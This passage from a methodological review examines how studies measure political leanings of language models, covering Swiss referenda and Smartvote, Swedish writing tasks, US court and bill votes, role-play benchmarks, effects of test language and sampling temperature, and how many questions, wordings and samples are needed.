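with answers coded from 0 for "no" to 100 for "yes". On the referenda, agreement was the share of votes on which the model followed the party's official recommendation. Barmettler then lined up the six main parties from left to right and computed the rank correlation (Spearman's rho) between a party's place in the line and the model's agreement with it. A value of -1 means that agreement falls with every step to the right, and +1 means that it rises.

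The eight models averaged -0.77 on Smartvote and +0.34 on the referenda. All eight scored higher on the referenda, so the significance test gave p = 0.008, the lowest value possible with eight pairs.

The positive figure doesn't show that the models are right-wing, because a model that agrees most with a centre party can also produce one. If a model agreed most with Die Mitte, the main centre party, followed by the liberal FDP, the Green Liberals, the Social Democrats, the Greens and the right-wing Swiss People's Party, its correlation would be 0.03. If the People's Party moved up to fourth place, ahead of the two left-wing parties, the correlation would be 0.54. The observed average lies between these two values, and five of the eight models did agree most with Die Mitte.

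The lean on Smartvote was also slight. The models agreed with the Social Democrats only 4 percentage points more than with Die Mitte, whereas on the referenda they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. On Barmettler's two-dimensional map of the Smartvote answers, the models are closest to the Green Liberals and Die Mitte.

Barmettler also found that a model's Smartvote position did not predict its direction on the referenda, measured as its agreement with the Social Democrats minus its agreement with the People's Party (rho = -0.25, p = 0.55). This is weaker evidence than the reversal. With eight models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 in either direction to be significant, and a rough confidence interval around -0.25 runs from -0.8 to +0.55. The models are also very alike on Smartvote, where all 66 together spread less along the main axis than the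 members of most single parties do. Scores this similar can't predict much about how the models will differ elsewhere, even if the questionnaire measures something real.

Two of the eight models rarely voted yes. Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's company xAI, did so on 3 of the 48 proposals, and Mistral Large on 8. The political direction of the proposals made little difference. Grok rejected 91% of those where yes was the progressive answer and 94% of those where yes was the conservative answer. For Mistral, the figures were 78% and 88%. Barmettler interprets this as an aversion to change.

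### Other explanations for the reversal

Aversion to change alone could produce part of the reversal. A model that always votes no agrees with each party as often as that party recommends voting no. Barmettler notes that the left-wing parties recommended change more often than the others in these votes, so a model that becomes more cautious moves away from them without making any left-right judgement. But six of the eight models voted yes about as often as no, and their correlations rose too.

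The answer scale also changed, from four options to two. Barmettler argues that this lowers agreement overall but cannot reverse its direction. An invented case with four questions shows that this claim is not true in general.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Agreement by squared difference | Agreement as yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 75 | 75 | 100 | 0 | | |
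| Left party | 25 | 25 | 100 | 0 | 87.5% | 50% |
| Centre party | 75 | 75 | 0 | 0 | 75% | 75% |

The model disagrees mildly with the left party on two questions and completely with the centre party on one. The squared formula gives the two mild disagreements less weight together than the complete one, so the left party is the closer match. Recoding "rather yes" as "yes" and "rather no" as "no" makes each mild disagreement count as much as the complete one, and the centre party becomes the closer match. This seems unlikely to explain the whole 26-point swing, but anyone with the data could check by recoding the Smartvote answers this way and recalculating agreement.

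A more serious possibility is that the models had memorised the results. GPT-5.4 voted with the Swiss majority on 47 of the 48 proposals. Barmettler accepts that memory could explain this but argues that it could not explain the reversal, because memory of the outcome does not determine which party a model agrees with. But it very nearly does, because a model that always votes with the winning side has the same agreement scores as the electorate. Its closest party will be the one that wins most often, which in Switzerland tends to be a party of the centre.

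Barmettler also compared votes from before and after each model's release, since a model can't have learned the result of a later vote, and found no significant drop in how often the models matched the majority. However, the two models with the most later votes, Cohere's Command A and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, had only eight each. Command A fell from 80% to 75% and Llama from 75% to 62.5%, but eight votes are too few to tell whether there was a real drop. Neither model was among those that matched the results most closely.

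At temperature zero, a model that gave "no" a 55% probability on every proposal would reject all 48. The two No-voters' results, including Grok's 45 rejections, could therefore come from a strong aversion or a weak one that is the same across proposals, and one answer per ballot can't distinguish them.

Barmettler's preferred explanation is that models endorse progressive principles but become cautious when they face a specific bill with trade-offs. However, Smartvote also asks about specific policies, such as a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, and the models read arguments for and against each one. In the main version of the referendum test, they read only a summary of each proposal. When Barmettler added background and arguments from both sides, the models voted the same way on 81% to 96% of the proposals. If trade-offs drove the result, spelling them out would probably have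 changed more votes.

The reversal is still a good reason not to predict a model's votes from its questionnaire score. It is much weaker evidence that the models are centrist, because recalled results and a tendency to answer no could produce the same pattern.

### Writing tasks before the Swedish election

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, a Swedish team (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write texts instead of casting votes. The team combined 107 issues, most of them from Swedish voter-advice questionnaires, with 77 writing tasks, including policy briefs, speeches and social media captions. Each combination had a neutral, a positive and a negative version. In the weeks before Sweden's September 2026 election, six models each wrote one text per prompt at temperature zero, producing 148,302 texts in total. Another model graded each text from "only pro"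 to "only con" or marked it as a refusal. The team has not finished checking these labels against human coders.

The results on one issue show how much the task matters. Given the neutral prompts about whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok 4.3 wrote 12 texts that were mostly or only in favour, 25 that were balanced and 37 that were mostly or only against, and it refused three times. A user could have received a one-sided text in either direction, depending on the kind of text they asked for. The average score, -0.46 on a scale from -2 ("only con") to +2 ("only pro"), could be mistaken for mild, steady opposition.

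Under neutral prompts, GPT wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 issues, while most of Grok's texts were exclusively supportive on 50. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any issue. This is partly due to the prompts. One of the paper's examples of a neutral prompt asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which is unlikely to produce an essay against it. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although these proposals point in opposite political directions. The researchers caution that "pro" means agreement with the proposal as written, not a position on the left or right.

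They also compared the texts with the positions of the eight parties in parliament. All six models were on average closest to the Social Democrats, at distances of 1.45 to 1.52, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents this as reassuring and quotes Bruinsma as saying that the models cannot be said to support any party.

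The study's distance measure is only limited evidence that the models are balanced. It codes the parties' positions as -2, -1, +1 or +2, with no zero, so a model that wrote perfectly balanced text on every issue would be between 1 and 2 points from every party. It would be closest to whichever party most often answered "agree" or "disagree" instead of "completely agree" or "completely disagree". All the distances in the study, from 1.45 to 1.92, are in this range. The models are about as far from each party as a writer with no opinions would be, but so is a model whose strong opinions match a party on some issues and contradict it on others.

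Individual issues are more informative. On requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, Grok scored +1.22, near the right-wing parties, while the other five models averaged -0.03. Grok was also more supportive than the others of prison for children, a ban on burqas in public and deportation for minor offences. Every model wrote about the same proposals, so a general tendency to support whatever the prompt names can't easily explain these gaps. Grok opposed the third legal gender and supported the repeal, so it leaned conservative on both.

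### Voters, legislators and judges

The American study by Aldahoul and colleagues changed both the questions and the group of people the models were compared with. Besides the voter survey, the researchers gave their models 1,221 bills from Congress and 1,749 cases that the US Supreme Court decided between 2006 and 2026. For each case, the model had to answer "Side A", "Side B" or "Neither". The models look much more liberal than voters but fairly moderate compared with judges.

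Even the court votes alone gave different results depending on the method of analysis. When the researchers placed judges and models on a single left-right scale, every model fell to the left of the moderately conservative justices John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy. When they counted agreements, most models sided about equally often with Democratic and Republican appointees. Many Supreme Court decisions are unanimous or nearly so, and these cases raise a model's agreement with both sides without indicating its politics.

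Some models' ideological rankings change sharply between instruments. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative on bills and among the most liberal in the voter survey, where it was well to the left of the average strong Democrat. Phi 3.5 MoE did the reverse. The votes on bills may contain too little political signal to show that these models' politics differ between the two settings.

Aldahoul and colleagues coded each vote as +1 if it matched the usual Republican vote and -1 if it matched the usual Democratic one, then calculated the variance for each model. The median variance for court cases was 0.99. With only two possible values, that means a split no more uneven than 55 to 45, which is close to random. The researchers suggest that the political direction of a case is rarely obvious from its text. They also describe the votes on bills as evenly split, but the median variance for bills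 was 0.66, which corresponds to about 79 to 21. Votes on bills are therefore probably some evidence of a model's politics, but votes on court cases are very little, so a moderate score among judges is weak evidence that a model is moderate.

### Four methods in one ranking

David Rozado's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* looks for agreement between instruments instead of conflict. Rozado tested 20 conversational models in four ways:

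- The first method compared their wording with 2,000 two-word phrases that one party in Congress uses much more than the other, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "illegal immigrants" for Republicans.
- For the second, GPT-4o mini labelled their policy recommendations on 27 topics as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning.
- The same model rated how positively they wrote about 290 public figures.
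- They also took three political questionnaires ten times each.

On average, the conversational models came out left of centre on all four methods. This is better evidence of a general lean than any one questionnaire, especially since three of the methods use ordinary text. But the methods are less independent than they look, because the phrase counts use the same policy recommendations and commentary as the second and third methods, and the same model labelled both sets of texts.

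The phrase measure may also score neutral writing as slightly left-leaning. In Rozado's study, RightwingGPT, a model fine-tuned on right-wing material, used Republican phrases only slightly more than Democratic ones, while LeftwingGPT used Democratic phrases much more. Rozado suggests that Democratic phrases may be more common in everyday English. However, the measure matched independent ratings of news outlets well, with a correlation of 0.80.

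Base models scored near the centre on the questionnaires but slightly to the left on the other three methods. Rozado attributes the difference to the incoherent answers that base models often give to questionnaires, which fits the earlier evidence that such models may answer according to the order of the options.

Rozado combined the four methods by converting each result into a standard score (the distance from the average model, measured in standard deviations) and averaging the scores. Google's small Gemma 1.1 2B ranked as the least biased conversational model and Gemini 1.5 Flash as the most. A standard score measures a model's position relative to the other models tested, not its distance from neutral. Averaging also hides any disagreement between the methods. Rozado acknowledges that a different mix of methods might produce a different ranking.

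### Putting the model in a story

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) uses role play to get past the neutral answers that chatbots give to direct questions. It has 20 scenarios, each with four stages that put increasing pressure on the model's character. In one, a city installs AI cameras to stop muggings, and a privacy group asks the character to sue. Crime drops, but the character gets a warning for a minor infraction, and finally the police wrongly interrogate the character. After each stage, the model writes down the character's thoughts and its response.

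Judge models then scored each response from 0 to 20 on ten traits, five of which count as liberal and five as conservative. The scores combine into an overall result from -100 (right) to +100 (left). Seven of the eight models scored clearly on the left, and Grok 4.1 scored slightly on the right.

The role play made the models take firmer stances. Their commitment averaged 3.08 out of 5 in answers to direct political questions and 4.47 during the scenarios. Their political direction barely changed as the pressure grew, with an average shift of 0.61 points between the first and last stages. These results suggest that the neutral tone of a direct answer and the lean that appears under pressure are separate things to measure. Khetan and Khetan acknowledge that the values expressed in the role play may belong to the character more than to the model.

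The scoring rule counts "nuanced pragmatism" as a liberal trait and "moral certainty" as a conservative one, so a model that carefully weighs both sides scores further left than one that makes the same decision bluntly. Part of the gap between Claude and Grok is therefore a difference in tone. These two traits account for about 7 of Claude's 28 points to the left and nearly 8 of Grok's 18 points to the right in the table of trait scores.

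The overall figures are also inconsistent. Grok's score is -7.8 in one table, -17.8 in another and -22.7 in the text. Grok is the furthest right of the eight models in both tables, but Claude is second-furthest right in the first and furthest left in the second. The ranking of the seven left-leaning models is therefore not very reliable.

The models' decisions were less liberal than their trait scores. Claude opposed a $25 minimum wage and a halfway house in the neighbourhood, and all eight models leaned against teaching gender theory in elementary schools. This resembles Barmettler's combination of progressive principles and cautious votes, and it is ambiguous for the same reason. All three proposals would change something, so a model that tends to reject change would oppose them whatever its politics. In a fourth scenario, however, several models supported a carbon tax, at least conditionally.

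### The language of the test

The language of a test is as much a part of its design as the scoring rule, because translation replaces every word the model reads. Barmettler ran the referenda in Switzerland's four national languages. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four on 98% of the proposals, but Mistral on only 50%. Llama approved 54% of the proposals in French and 94% in Italian. Mistral, which rejected most proposals in German, approved 82% of those it answered in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. It refused to answer 42% of the Romansh ballots. Counting those as No would reduce its approval rate to about 48%, still nearly three times its approval rate in German.

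Mistral's apparent aversion to change did not show up when it was tested in Romansh. Smartvote was run only in German, so nobody knows whether the left-wing gradient in its results would look the same in Italian.

In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of changing the language with the effect of changing the model. They asked 11 models to write about 14 topics in 16 languages. For each combination, the model wrote ten passages in favour, ten against and ten in response to a neutral request, about 74,000 in total.

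The researchers then converted each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each combination of model, language and topic, they trained a simple classifier to separate the passages in favour from those against. The classifier placed the neutral passages on a scale between the two sides, and the researchers call the average position of these passages the neutral point. If a model's neutral passages on immigration closely resemble its own arguments in favour, the neutral point is close to that side.

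About 88% of the variation was between passages with the same model, language and topic, and came from differences in how the prompts were worded. A check at temperature zero gave the same split. Language accounted for 62% of the remaining 12%, topic for 26% and model for 12%, so language explained about 7.4% of all the variation and model about 1.4%. The effect of language was about five times that of the model, but both were small compared with the effect of rewording a prompt.

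Nearly all of the language effect depended on the topic. A language may move the text toward one side on democracy and toward the other on another topic, so testers can't correct for it by subtracting a constant. The pattern was similar across models, with the average of ten models predicting the eleventh at a mean correlation of 0.61.

That similarity could come from the translation, because all the models received the same translated phrases. To estimate how much this matters, the researchers compared prompts in the same language that used different near-synonyms, such as "about" and "regarding" in the neutral requests. The neutral point moved by 0.163 units when they swapped such words, 0.284 when they changed the language and 0.085 when they changed the model. The language effect is larger than the effect of changing one word, but the difference is small enough that a second, independent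 translation would still be useful.

These results seem to contradict Sakhawat and colleagues' finding that differences between models explained more than 90% of the variance in questionnaire scores, but the two studies measure different things. A questionnaire compares all models against one fixed scale. *Clash of Languages* measures each model against its own arguments, so if all of a model's writing is shifted to the left, including its arguments for the right, much of that shift disappears from the result. The method is therefore better at detecting inconsistency between languages than a lean present in all of a model's writing, which it detects poorly. It also doesn't place models on a left-right scale, since "in favour" means something different for each topic.

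None of this supports the idea that a model adopts the politics of a language's speakers. Barmettler found that the differences between the models' German and French answers did not match the real voting gap between German-speaking and French-speaking cantons, although a test on 48 votes would often miss a moderate correlation. Amayuelas and colleagues found no more alignment with cultural values than chance would produce. *Navigating the digital spectrum* attributes its shifts between languages to drift in the measurement rather than to distinct cultural reasoning.

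### Whether the models or the scales disagree

Results from different instruments agree most on broad comparisons. The six models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested leaned left on all three questionnaires under the default prompt. On survey questions that clearly divide the US parties, their answers were closer to those of Democrats 75% to 82% of the time. Grok was to the right of most other models on the Swedish writing tasks, in *PoliticsBench*, and in the voter survey that Aldahoul and colleagues used, despite the differences in country, format and scoring. When several different instruments place a model on the same side of the others, the difference probably comes from the model rather than the test.

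Claims that a model is moderate or close to a certain party are less reliable, because instruments differ in how they score a respondent with no political views.

| Instrument | Respondent without a political side | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Smartvote, scored by squared difference | Puts every answer at the midpoint | At least 75% agreement with every party |
| Swiss referenda | Always votes no | Closest to the party that recommends "no" most often |
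| Swedish writing tasks | Always writes balanced text | Between 1 and 2 points from every party, closest to the one with the mildest answers |
| *PoliticsBench* | Weighs both sides carefully | Left of centre, because nuance counts as liberal |
| Supreme Court cases | Chooses at random | Similar agreement with both groups of justices |

The same apolitical habit can thus make a model score as a centrist, a Social Democrat or a liberal, depending on the test. Testers could calculate the score this habit gets on each test before testing any model, and report how far each model is from that baseline. They would then know whether "closest to the centre party" reflects a political position or only the scoring rule.

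Some results would still conflict if the scales were corrected. Both the Swiss and the Swedish study tested Mistral Large 2512 at temperature zero. It rejected 40 of the 48 Swiss proposals in German. When it was asked for texts in Swedish, most of its texts were exclusively supportive on 31 of the 107 issues, and there was no issue on which most were opposing. The same version tends to reject proposals on a ballot and argue in favour when asked for an essay, so neither "averse to change" nor "agreeable" describes it in general.

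The proposals, countries and languages also differed between those two studies, so the format may not be the whole reason. A cleaner experiment would put the same proposals to the same model in one language, once as ballots and once as writing tasks. Röttger and colleagues came close to this with the Political Compass statements. The two models they tested switched from agreement to disagreement on about a third of the statements when the models wrote freely. Some of the conflict between instruments is therefore a real change in what the model writes, and users who ask for a vote or a speech will encounter it too.

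## Experiments that vary the sampling temperature

Some testers set a model's temperature to zero to make their results repeatable. However, of the 12 Political Compass articles that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, eight did not report their generation settings, and some of those eight very likely ran each prompt once at a non-zero default temperature. A score published from such a run could be one of a wide range that repeated runs would produce.

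### From scores to answers

Before it chooses a token, a model computes a score z for every candidate. The temperature T enters when the software converts these scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here p_i is the probability of option i, and the sum runs over all the options. A low temperature magnifies the differences between the scores and a high one shrinks them. As T approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring option approaches 1, which is equivalent to greedy decoding.

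Suppose a model gives "strongly disagree" a score of 0, "disagree" 1, "agree" 1.5 and "strongly agree" 0. Greedy decoding always returns "agree". At T = 1, the two agreeing options have a combined probability of about 60%, so the model disagrees in about four runs out of ten. If the tester rewords the statement slightly and the score for "disagree" rises from 1 to 1.6, greedy decoding switches to "disagree", while the probability of agreement at T = 1 falls only to about 48%.

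Haller and colleagues found such a flip in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model whether "innocent individuals" have no need to fear state security measures, and then asked the same about "a person who has not committed any crime". Its most likely answer changed from "no" to "yes".

In the earlier wording experiments, Röttger and colleagues used a temperature of zero when they found that GPT-3.5 switched sides on 23 of the 62 Political Compass statements. Some of those switches may reflect large changes in the model's scores and others tiny ones, but the answers at temperature zero don't by themselves show which.

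Greedy decoding can also report the less likely side. If the scores are 0, 1.6, 1.5 and 1.5, in the same order as before, it returns "disagree", although the two agreeing options together have a probability of 60%.

### Where the variation goes

In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues separate these two kinds of instability with the law of total variance:

Var(C) = E_s[Var(C | s)] + Var_s(E[C | s])

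C is the model's score on one axis of the Political Compass, and s is one version of the prompt. The first term is the variance of the score when the prompt stays the same, averaged over the prompts. The researchers call it response entropy, although it is not an entropy in the mathematical sense. The second term is prompt sensitivity, the variance of the average score from one prompt to another.

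The invented model shows how changing the temperature shifts variance from one term to the other. In the table, an agreeing answer counts as 1 and a disagreeing answer as 0, and the tester is assumed to use both wordings equally often.

| Temperature | Agreement, first wording | Agreement, second wording | Response entropy | Prompt sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.250 |
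| 0.5 | 72% | 45% | 0.226 | 0.017 |
| 1 | 60% | 48% | 0.245 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 54% | 49% | 0.249 | 0.001 |

The total stays between 0.24 and 0.25 throughout. At temperature zero all of it is prompt sensitivity, and at higher temperatures nearly all of it is response entropy. A tester who used only the first wording at temperature zero would see perfect consistency and miss the prompt sensitivity.

The total variance can also change. If the score for "agree" were 4 instead of 1.5, both wordings would give "agree" under greedy decoding, and both kinds of variance would disappear. Lowering the temperature therefore removes noise where the model has a clear preference. Where the options are close, it hides the model's uncertainty, which then appears as a difference between wordings. Which effect is larger depends on how many items in the questionnaire have options with similar scores.

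### The sweep from zero to two

Debevc and colleagues traced both components from T = 0 to T = 2 for their four largest models. They left out the smaller ones, which stayed near the centre of the compass at every temperature. For each setting they also computed the signal, their term for how far apart the model's average positions are when it adopts different political personas.

The signal fell steadily as the temperature rose, in every model and on both axes. This is partly a mathematical effect, because at a very high temperature every option becomes equally likely and all personas end up at the same point. The same effect pulls an unprompted model's score towards the centre, so the size of a reported lean depends on the temperature even if the model's ranking of the options never changes.

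Total volatility, the two kinds of variance combined, stayed roughly flat. As in the invented example, lowering the temperature mostly replaced response entropy with prompt sensitivity. This is the more informative result because the arithmetic did not guarantee it. It suggests that on many of the statements, the models' probabilities were closely split between answers, which made greedy decoding look more stable than it was.

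Gemma's curves were fairly flat, even near T = 0, while Qwen's were much steeper. The researchers take Gemma's flat curves as a sign of overconfidence from its later training. If one option already has nearly all the probability at T = 1, lowering the temperature changes little. At T = 1, Qwen's prompt sensitivity was lower on the social axis than on the economic axis, but greedy decoding raised it enough to reverse that order. Comparing Gemma and Qwen at a single temperature therefore measures differences in their confidence as well as their politics.

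Debevc and colleagues use only a model's most likely answer to each statement when they check whether its answers lean in the same political direction. That answer is the same at every temperature, but it can still change with the wording.

### Is a temperature of one the best choice?

Debevc and colleagues recommend a temperature of 1 as the best balance. They argue that it maximizes the signal, avoids inflating prompt sensitivity, and produces noise in the proportions expected from the questionnaire's scoring.

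The first reason contradicts the paper's curves, which show that the signal is strongest at T = 0 and falls steadily as the temperature rises. Since total volatility is roughly flat, the ratio of signal to total noise is also highest at low temperatures.

The second reason counts against T = 0, but it would also favour T = 2 over T = 1. The third depends on how the items are weighted. Moving between the extreme answers to an economic statement shifts the score by 1.11 points on average, compared with 0.47 for a social one. Purely random answers would therefore give a standard deviation of about 2.0 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis. It is reassuring if a real model's scores also vary more on the economic axis, but this wouldn't justify choosing T = 1 in particular, because higher temperatures bring any model closer to random answers.

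Their method supports a better argument. They calculate the expected score directly from the model's probabilities, so only prompt sensitivity, not response entropy, adds error to their estimate of the average. The relevant ratio is then signal to prompt sensitivity. Both fall as the temperature rises, so their ratio could peak at an intermediate temperature. The researchers don't make this argument, and the peak could differ between Gemma and Qwen.

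T = 1 is still a sensible convention because dividing the model's scores by 1 leaves them unchanged. This makes results easier to compare across studies, but it doesn't mean T = 1 is the best setting.

### Why average results often look unaffected

Other experiments have found that temperature hardly changes average results. Kamal and colleagues compared two temperatures on the Political Compass and 8 Values tests and found no significant effect on the average scores of any of their four main models.

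For two of those models, Falcon and Mistral, the comparison may not have tested temperature at all. The F-statistic divides the difference between the two settings by the variation within them, and on 8 Values it was below 10^-28 for both models. Ordinary random variation would produce a far larger number, so the averages at the two temperatures must have been identical. Either the software wasn't sampling, or these models gave their preferred answers such high probability that sampling never changed one. The null result is more meaningful for Gemma and Llama, but the test treated the large differences between prompts as noise, which makes a small temperature effect hard to detect. It also compared only averages, so it could not show whether the spread of scores had changed.

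*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes a larger check, in which Llama 3.3 70B compared 15 countries on six traits in five contexts. The overall rankings at temperatures from 0 to 0.8 were nearly identical to those at 1.0, with mean rank correlations of at least 0.976. Context made a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons at a temperature of 1.0, and in 25 to 31 at lower temperatures. This increase is consistent with the model being more sensitive to its prompt at lower temperatures, but less random noise also makes the same difference easier to detect.

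A model's strong preference can persist at high temperatures. *B-score* (2025) reports that GPT-4o kept leaning towards Biden over 1,000 separate queries as the temperature rose from 0 to 1.5, and that it still chose the digit 7 about 40% of the time at the highest setting. Both preferences can persist because raising the temperature brings the probabilities closer together but never changes their order.

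A higher temperature also does not make a model's answers vary as much as people's do. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) tested how well models reproduce human political preferences. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 changed the models' average agreement with the matched humans only from 0.542 to 0.540, and increased the variance of their answers only from 2.8% to 3.1% of the human variance.

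### Temperature in written text

Most of this evidence comes from short answers. Amayuelas and colleagues tested the effect of temperature on free text in *Clash of Languages*, which compares models across languages and topics. They first generated the passages at a temperature of 0.7, then regenerated all the neutral ones at zero for five of their 11 models, using the same prompts and scoring.

The wording of the passages differed between the two temperatures, but the average neutral point (where a model's neutral passages fall between its own arguments for and against) barely changed. Averaged over the models for each combination of language and topic, the neutral points at the two temperatures correlated at r = 0.967. Without averaging over the models, the correlation was lower, at 0.878.

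Free text is less sensitive to sampling randomness than a forced choice because no single token decides the score. A passage contains many small random choices, and their effects partly cancel out. A forced choice has a threshold, so a small change in one score can turn "agree" into "disagree". Averaging reduces the randomness further, since a single cell contains ten neutral passages and an average over five models contains fifty. If the random differences between passages are independent, the standard deviation of the average is about 32% of a single passage's with ten passages and 14% with fifty.

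A high correlation doesn't rule out a shift that affects every cell equally, but any such shift could be no larger than 0.309 units, the largest change in any cell. That is slightly more than the 0.284 units by which a change of language typically moved the neutral point. Temperature can therefore matter for a claim about one model on one topic in one language, even though the overall pattern holds.

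Changing the prompts affected a single cell's result much more than changing the temperature. The researchers estimated that a cell's results would have a correlation of only 0.398 across different prompts at the same temperature. The 0.878 came from reusing the same ten prompts at different temperatures.

The spread within cells also made up almost the same share of the total variance at both temperatures, 87.3% at 0.7 and 86.8% at zero. Amayuelas and colleagues conclude that this spread comes from the wording of the prompts and not from sampling. That is nearly certain at zero, where little else can vary, but it does not follow for 0.7. Sampling noise may have been small from the start, or prompt sensitivity may have replaced it as the temperature fell, as happened in the Qwen models. Each passage came from a different prompt, so the design can't separate sampling noise from prompt sensitivity.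 Sampling each prompt several times at 0.7 would separate them.

### Reading probabilities instead of sampling answers

A tester with access to a model's probabilities doesn't need to sample answers. Debevc and colleagues, for example, calculated their temperature sweep from scores the models had already produced. Sampling would give a noisier version of the same result. If the true probability of agreement is 60%, the share of agreeing answers in a sample of a hundred has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. Reading probabilities also takes less computing time. Their direct scoring took about 40 hours on graphics processors (GPUs), while the smaller, English-only experiment with written answers took about 672.

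Reading first-token probabilities and having the model generate an answer can give different results when the model would not have begun its answer with one of the labels. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) tested this with 32 million simulated answers to political surveys in the US and Germany. They changed the order and labelling of the options and measured how well the results agreed across these changes, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement was 0.27 when the researchers used first-token probabilities. It was 0.74 when the model generated an answer in a format that allowed only valid options, and 0.76 when it wrote freely and then classified its own text.

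They advise against reading token probabilities for simulated surveys. Their models predicted how particular people would answer, so the advice may not apply to tests of a model's own political lean, but it is a reason to check token probabilities against generated answers first. There was no clear pattern in whether greedy decoding or the default temperature better predicted individual people's answers.

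Access to token probabilities is often limited too. Ahnert and colleagues note that OpenAI's interface returns probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, so an unlikely answer option may have no reported probability. Haller and colleagues used the top ten. For the largest Llama model, their provider gave only the probability of the generated token, so they had to force the model to output "yes" and "no" in turn.

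Haller and colleagues acknowledge that the result still depends on temperature when it is calculated from the model's probabilities. Suppose 55% of the politicians in their data said "yes" and the model gives "yes" a 60% probability for every politician at T = 1. By their definition, its bias is +5 points. At T = 2, the probability falls to about 55% and the bias practically disappears, while at T = 0 the bias is +45 points. Haller and colleagues set T = 1 for all their models, which makes the models comparable, but the size of the bias still depends on that setting.

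### Which temperature do users get?

For a claim about a product, the relevant temperature is the one the product uses, which can be zero. A company that sorts posts into "hateful" and "not hateful", for example, may choose zero to make its decisions repeatable. Its users then face the full prompt sensitivity of greedy decoding, including sudden flips between labels, which a test at T = 1 would understate.

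Matching a test's temperature to a chatbot's is harder, because a company can change the setting without showing it to users. Amayuelas and colleagues describe 0.7 as the setting that deployments use, but one value for 11 models from nine developers can only be approximate. For written answers, Debevc and colleagues based their settings on the providers' guidelines, using 1.0 for Gemma, 0.7 for Qwen without extended reasoning and 0.6 for Qwen with it. A temperature of 1.0 therefore suits Gemma, whose results hardly change with temperature, but is too high for Qwen, whose results change a lot.

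Other sampling settings also affect the answers. Qwen's settings without reasoning include a top-p of 0.8, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 80% and discards the rest. With the scores from the first example and a temperature of 0.7, "agree" has a probability of 58% and "disagree" 28%, so only these two remain. A tester who reads the full probabilities would report that the model takes a strong position in about 14% of its answers, but a user with these settings would never see one.

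Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. *DIF* (2025) notes that many commercial providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, offer no option for greedy decoding, only controls for temperature or top-p. During the rerun at temperature zero by Amayuelas and colleagues, one model's provider served it from two different systems, which added some variation.

When a model reasons before it answers, much of the randomness enters in the reasoning. Suppose a model reasons to agreement in 60% of runs and to disagreement in 40%, then picks the matching label with 99% probability. A tester who reads the label probabilities after one run will see near certainty for one label, and has to generate the reasoning several times to find the 60%. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, the written answer and the final label agreed in 95% of the cases where both were clear. This suggests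 that the problem is realistic, because the label mostly repeats what the model has already written.

Qwen's social scores also varied less across prompts with extended reasoning than without it in all 24 matched comparisons. The typical standard deviation was 56% as large, though the two modes also ran with different settings. Debevc and colleagues warn against treating the narrower range as a more precise measurement of the same position, because the average economic score also moved left. A tester who wants to know what answers users see in reasoning mode has to run that mode with its own settings.

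## How many questions, wordings and samples are needed

A study that reports 10,000 answers may have asked 10,000 questions once each or one question 10,000 times, and these designs give very different information. Three numbers need to be kept separate: the number of questions (n), the number of wordings of each question (m), and the number of samples, or repeated answers, for each wording (k).

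### What each kind of repetition reduces

If a tester repeated a whole study with new questions, wordings and samples, the mean score would come out somewhat different. The variance of the mean measures how different. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits it into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness of the answers. Adding a part for wording gives the approximate formula

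Var(mean) ≈ V_question/n + V_wording/(nm) + V_sample/(nmk)

V_question is the variance in the model's average answer between questions. V_wording is the variance between wordings of the same question (prompt sensitivity), and V_sample is the variance between repeated answers to one prompt (response entropy). The square root of the total is the standard error, and the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is a 95% confidence interval.

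More questions reduce all three terms, more wordings reduce the last two, and more samples reduce only the last, so extra samples soon add little. In an example from Miller that has no wording term, taking two samples per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and taking six cuts it by five ninths. The most that extra samples can cut it by is two thirds.

The formula assumes that the tester draws the questions independently, writes separate wordings for each one, and collects each answer in a new conversation. Most political tests break the second assumption because they put the same introduction in front of every statement. If "What is your view" makes a model slightly more agreeable on every statement, asking more questions won't average out that error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives a longer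 formula that accounts for this, in effect by adding a term V_shared/m, which only more wordings can reduce.

### Fixed lists and wider populations

Suppose a tester uses all 38 statements of the 2025 Wahl-O-Mat and reports how closely a model matches each party on it. Another tester would use the same 38 statements, so the choice of questions adds no error and V_question/n can be left out of the formula. If the tester instead concludes that the model leans left on German politics, V_question/n has to be included, because the 38 statements are then a sample of the many that could have been on the list.

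*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, calls these two targets benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second, according to NIST's summary, *New Report*. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares the case of fixed questions to a driving theory test whose questions are public. Wang considers this case the exception, since most testers want to know about an ability, not particular questions.

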